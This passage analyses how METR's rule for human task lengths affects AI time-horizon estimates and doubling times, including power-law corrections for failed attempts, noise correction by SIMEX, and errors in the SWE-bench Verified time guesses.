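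Zhao proves more generally that if each task has its own level of difficulty, unrelated to its length, a Weibull curve over task length gives only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. Hamilton's shape of 0.37 for people is therefore compatible with any shape within tasks of 0.37 or more, so people's failure rate could fall, stay constant or rise during a task. Testing more tasks of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

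Repeated runs of the same task provide more information because they share its difficulty. If the failure rate stays constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed at a given length equals the chance that one run succeeds at twice that length. If the rate rises, both runs succeed more often than this. Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of the sets of repeated AI runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if task length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent. This fits Moss's finding that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

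Zhao's estimates from repeated runs give no evidence that AI systems' failure rates fall during a task. In the newer of METR's two data releases, Zhao's main analysis suggests that the rate rises for nine of the ten strongest models, but an analysis of only the tasks that baseliners timed suggests this for none of them. Interpreting the estimates as changes during a task also requires assuming that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

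All these curves still use METR's task lengths, so they include any bias from dropping failed attempts, as acknowledged in the crossing-point proposal. If correcting this bias doubled the lengths, GPT-5's crossing point would move from 4.5 to 9 hours, even though neither GPT-5 nor the baseliners had done any better.

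## How much would another rule change the time horizons of AI systems?

Doubling every task length would double every 50% horizon and the crossing point but leave the doubling time unchanged. A rule that counts failures would barely change the lengths of short tasks, which nearly everyone finishes, but it could more than double the lengths of long ones. Its effect on the trend depends on how fast the correction grows with task length.

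### From task lengths to horizons

A power law is a simple way to describe such a correction:

$$t_{\text{new}} = A\,t^{\,b}$$

If $b = 1$, every length changes by the same factor $A$. If $b$ is above 1, long tasks grow by a larger factor than short ones. Solving for $\log t$ and substituting it into METR's formula gives

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{b}\big(\log(A h^b) - \log t_{\text{new}}\big)\right)$$

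This is another logistic curve, with horizon $A h^b$ and slope $\beta/b$. It predicts the same chance of success on every task as before, so refitting the data gives exactly these values. (Until March 2026 this was only approximately true, because METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes.)

The 80% horizon follows the same rule as the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, a $b$ of 1.2 increases that ratio to 6.9. Each doubling of $h$ multiplies the new horizon by $2^b$, which is $b$ doublings, so a doubling time of $D$ becomes $D/b$. The constant $A$ doesn't affect the doubling time.

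If switching to an arithmetic mean lengthened every task by the 25% that METR quotes, o3's horizon would rise from 110 to 138 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same.

### What the alternatives would do

Suppose that human success falls from 90% on 15-minute tasks to 30% on 8-hour tasks, with lengths measured by the current rule. Suppose also that everyone who failed ran out of time, and that the logged times have a standard deviation of 0.78. The log-normal correction from earlier then makes the true median 1.16 times the success-only average on the short tasks and 2.5 times on the long ones. Over this range,

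$$b = 1 + \frac{\log(2.47/1.16)}{\log(480/15)} \approx 1.22$$

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, which would become about 170. The same assumptions give results for the other rules:

| Rule | Factor at 15 minutes | Factor at 8 hours | $b$ | A 2-hour horizon becomes | A 207-day doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of successes | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 2.3 hours | 215 days |
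| Lower quartile, counting failures | 0.69 | 1.46 | 1.22 | 2.2 hours | 170 days |
| Median, counting failures | 1.16 | 2.5 | 1.22 | 3.7 hours | 170 days |
| Expected effort per success | 1.57 | 4.9 | 1.33 | 6.2 hours | 156 days |

The lower quartile and the median give different horizons but the same trend, because they differ by a constant factor if the spread of completion times is constant. The arithmetic mean gives a slightly slower trend because it is nearly equal to the geometric mean on hard tasks, where most people run out of time and the remaining successful times are close together.

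These results depend on assumptions that METR's data don't fully satisfy. If everyone who failed had run out of time, the time limits would have to be about 47 minutes for the short tasks and 13 hours for the long ones, but METR paid people for at most eight hours. The next table varies the assumptions for the median. Where it assumes that only some failures are time-outs, it leaves out the other people who failed, on the assumption that they lacked the expertise.

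| Assumption | Factor at 15 minutes | Factor at 8 hours | $b$ | 207 days becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are time-outs | 1.16 | 2.5 | 1.22 | 170 days |
| Half are time-outs | 1.09 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 177 days |
| A quarter are time-outs | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.12 | 185 days |
| All are time-outs, with a spread of 1.29 | 1.29 | 4.5 | 1.36 | 152 days |
| All are time-outs, with success rates of 74% and 29% | 1.41 | 2.5 | 1.17 | 177 days |

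The last row uses success rates from the logistic curve fitted to METR's baseliners. On that curve, the success rate for 15-minute tasks is well below 90%, so short tasks also need a larger correction, and the trend changes less.

### Which part of the trend would change?

The 207-day doubling time covers a period in which horizons grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. Most of this growth happened at lengths where nearly everyone succeeds, so $b = 1.22$ is too high for the period as a whole. If 95% of people succeed on two-second tasks, the correction factor is 1.09 at that length, compared with 1.8 at 110 minutes in the first illustration. This difference adds 0.7 doublings to the 11.7 between GPT-2 and o3, which shortens the doubling time only to about 195 days. This supports METR's argument that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend.

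METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and much of that growth was between 15 minutes and eight hours. Correcting for failures would divide the doubling time by 1.22, reducing it to 73 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would rise from 60 to 94 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 5.3 to 12.1 hours. The acceleration since 2024 would look stronger, as Kwa and colleagues expected.

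Forecasts are more sensitive to $b$ than to $A$. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, an AI system with a horizon of one month (167 working hours) would arrive 4.8 years after o1. Halving all horizons would delay it by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Horizons have grown faster since, so the forecast is out of date, but the comparison still holds. If the correction with $b = 1.22$ continued to apply beyond eight hours, the system would arrive 3.7 years after o1 instead of 4.8.

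A task that is about 46 hours long under the current rule would count as one month long under the new one, so AI systems would reach one-month tasks sooner without improving any faster. A forecast about a particular piece of work, such as writing a given program, wouldn't change.

Another rule would also change results that other researchers derive from METR's task lengths. Liu and colleagues use those lengths to convert difficulty for AI systems into human time on other benchmarks. Each extra unit of difficulty would correspond to 2.7 times as much human time, instead of 2.26 times.

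Zhao tests whether an AI agent's failure rate rises during a task by using the distance between two success curves on the logarithmic length axis. A distance below one suggests a rising rate. Zhao converts another group's averages for METR's two data releases into distances of 0.61 and 0.63. With $b = 1.22$, these would become 0.74 and 0.77, still below one but closer to it.

### A measured case

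The failure correction is hypothetical, but METR has seen a trend change because of an error that depends on task length. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had guessed how long an engineer would need. The doubling time on that set was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

Kwa and colleagues checked the guesses by having contractors attempt six of the issues. Annotators had put four of them at under 15 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues entered these as 3.9 minutes, but the contractors took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. The other two, entered as 120 minutes, took 131.6 minutes. The guesses were far too short for the easy issues and about right for the harder ones, which stretches the range of task lengths and makes progress look faster than it was.

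Applying the power law to the guessed and measured times gives $b = \log(131.6/32.9)/\log(120/3.9) \approx 0.40$, which lengthens the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified from 70 days to about 173. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but the correction reduces the 62-fold growth to about fivefold. Six issues are too few to estimate $b$ precisely, but the error in the guessed times seems large enough to explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks.

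### Noise has the opposite effect

Noise probably makes most of the longest tasks look too long, as Barry argued in METR's March 2026 post. The shrinkage formula from earlier gives a rough idea of the size of this error. In a suite with a typical length of one hour and a standard deviation of 1.7 in log length, a task that a researcher estimates at 16 hours typically has a true length of about 7.4 hours ($b = 0.72$). If the 16 hours are instead the average of three successful attempts, the true length is typically about 13 hours ($b = 0.93$). Noise therefore makes progress look faster than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of dropping failures.

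Barry estimated the effect on horizons with simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, the correction mentioned earlier that adds artificial noise and extrapolates back to none. He multiplied the lengths by random factors, using the spreads he had measured for baselines and for researchers' estimates. He left the SWAA tasks unchanged. For each amount of extra noise, he created 200 versions of the data and refitted the horizon. He then fitted the curve

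$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{g\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the added noise relative to the noise already present, $h(\lambda)$ is the horizon at that level and $g$ is the growth rate to be estimated. Setting $\lambda = -1$ extrapolates to data without noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the 50% horizon by about 57% on average. Extrapolating back to zero noise therefore lowers it by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The same extrapolation raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

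The uncertainty is very large. Adding the same amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% in the 50% horizons of leading models. The method also assumes that the trend seen when adding noise continues when removing it, which nobody can check directly.

The effect of the noise correction also depends on the shape of the curve. Barry tried requiring all AI systems to have the same slope, which predicted results on unseen task families best. With that shared slope, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 8.4 hours before the correction and 7.9 hours after it, a drop of 6%. The standard curve and the shared-slope curve differed by more than three hours before the correction but agreed to within a quarter of an hour afterwards. This suggests that much of the 12-hour figure comes from how the standard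 curve responds to noise, although the agreement could be partly luck.

Noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon for systems before Opus 4.5. The correction mostly lowers the horizons of the newest systems, so it would make the recent trend slower and leave the older one nearly unchanged.

Barry also tried a simpler change, counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15% and had less effect on older systems and on 80% horizons. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry took as a sign that wildly overestimated long tasks aren't responsible for them. But those horizons are extrapolations, because no task in the capped data is longer than eight hours. The cap also can't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task estimated at six hours.

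### Would the two corrections cancel?

Barry left failed baseliners out because including them would have meant restructuring the model, and Nguyen and Fithian and Zhao don't correct for them either. A rough calculation can show the combined effect of correcting for noise and failures on Opus 4.6's horizon. In the illustration where all failures are time-outs, the noise-corrected horizon of 7.6 hours would rise to about 19 hours. If only a quarter of the failures are time-outs, it would rise to 12.1 hours, almost exactly METR's original figure. So whether METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 is too long or too short could depend on why people failed. The calculation applies the failure correction to every long task, including those whose lengths are estimates, and is subject to all the uncertainty in Barry's result.

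A proper reanalysis would have to correct each task separately. With a log-normal fit, the invented task would go from 3.46 to 5.5 hours, but a task that everyone completes in an average of 3.46 hours would keep that length. These two tasks are equally difficult under the current fit but wouldn't be under the new one, and no single power law describes such a change. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve would adapt to almost any correction that stretches the scale, but it can't account for changes in the order of the tasks.

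Correcting for failures requires the length and outcome of every failed human attempt, which the table of AI runs that outsiders commonly use doesn't include. The table gives one human time per task, as *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* points out, and a field that shows whether that time is a baseline or an estimate.

### Long tasks without a measured time

A new averaging rule would not change the lengths assigned to most of the longest tasks, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. In the previous suite, it had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks.

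*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench with lengths based on human baselines, none above 18.5 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 has 162 tasks from these two sets, so about 40% of them have estimated lengths. The share is 84% among tasks of eight hours or more and about 30% among shorter ones. If nobody completed a task, its creator or another author who knew it well estimated how long it would take.

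Changing the averaging rule would not change the forecasts, but they may share the current rule's bias because researchers based them partly on successful times for similar tasks. Barry also treated the successful times as the correct values when he measured how noisy the forecasts were. A forecast that matched those times would underestimate the median time for everyone, including those who fail.

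Correcting only the measured task lengths could rank the tasks in a strange order. Suppose 30% of people finish a task, in five hours on average, and everyone else runs out of time. Its corrected length would be about 12 hours, longer than a task that nobody has finished but that a researcher estimated at 10 hours. To avoid this, METR would have to revise the estimates too, or use a method such as the pooled model.

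In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa reports Cunningham's point that systematic errors in these lengths could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. Suppose the true horizon doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours, but researchers estimate that the 8-hour tasks take 16. The measured horizons would be 1, 2, 4 and 16 hours, and steady progress would appear to speed up at the end. If researchers had estimated 5 hours for those tasks, progress would appear to stall. The AI systems' results can't distinguish a sudden improvement on long tasks from an error in the tasks' lengths, because both can produce the same horizons.

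Leaving out the tasks whose lengths were estimated would avoid the problem but reduce precision. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, a METR researcher calculated that the post's analysis, which kept only higher-quality data, made the error bars on the trend 6.9 times larger. The researcher wished METR had baselines for every task but expected it to move on to other methods before it got them.

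A few tasks can also change a horizon as much as a new rule would. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry traced almost all of the drop to the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR assigns these tasks a length of eight hours each, so a new averaging rule wouldn't change their lengths.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new version still averaged only the successful attempts, but it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human times of 26 others. The set of AI systems also changed somewhat. In the power law, this drop corresponds to a $b$ of 1.26, slightly more than the 1.22 from treating every failure as a time-out.
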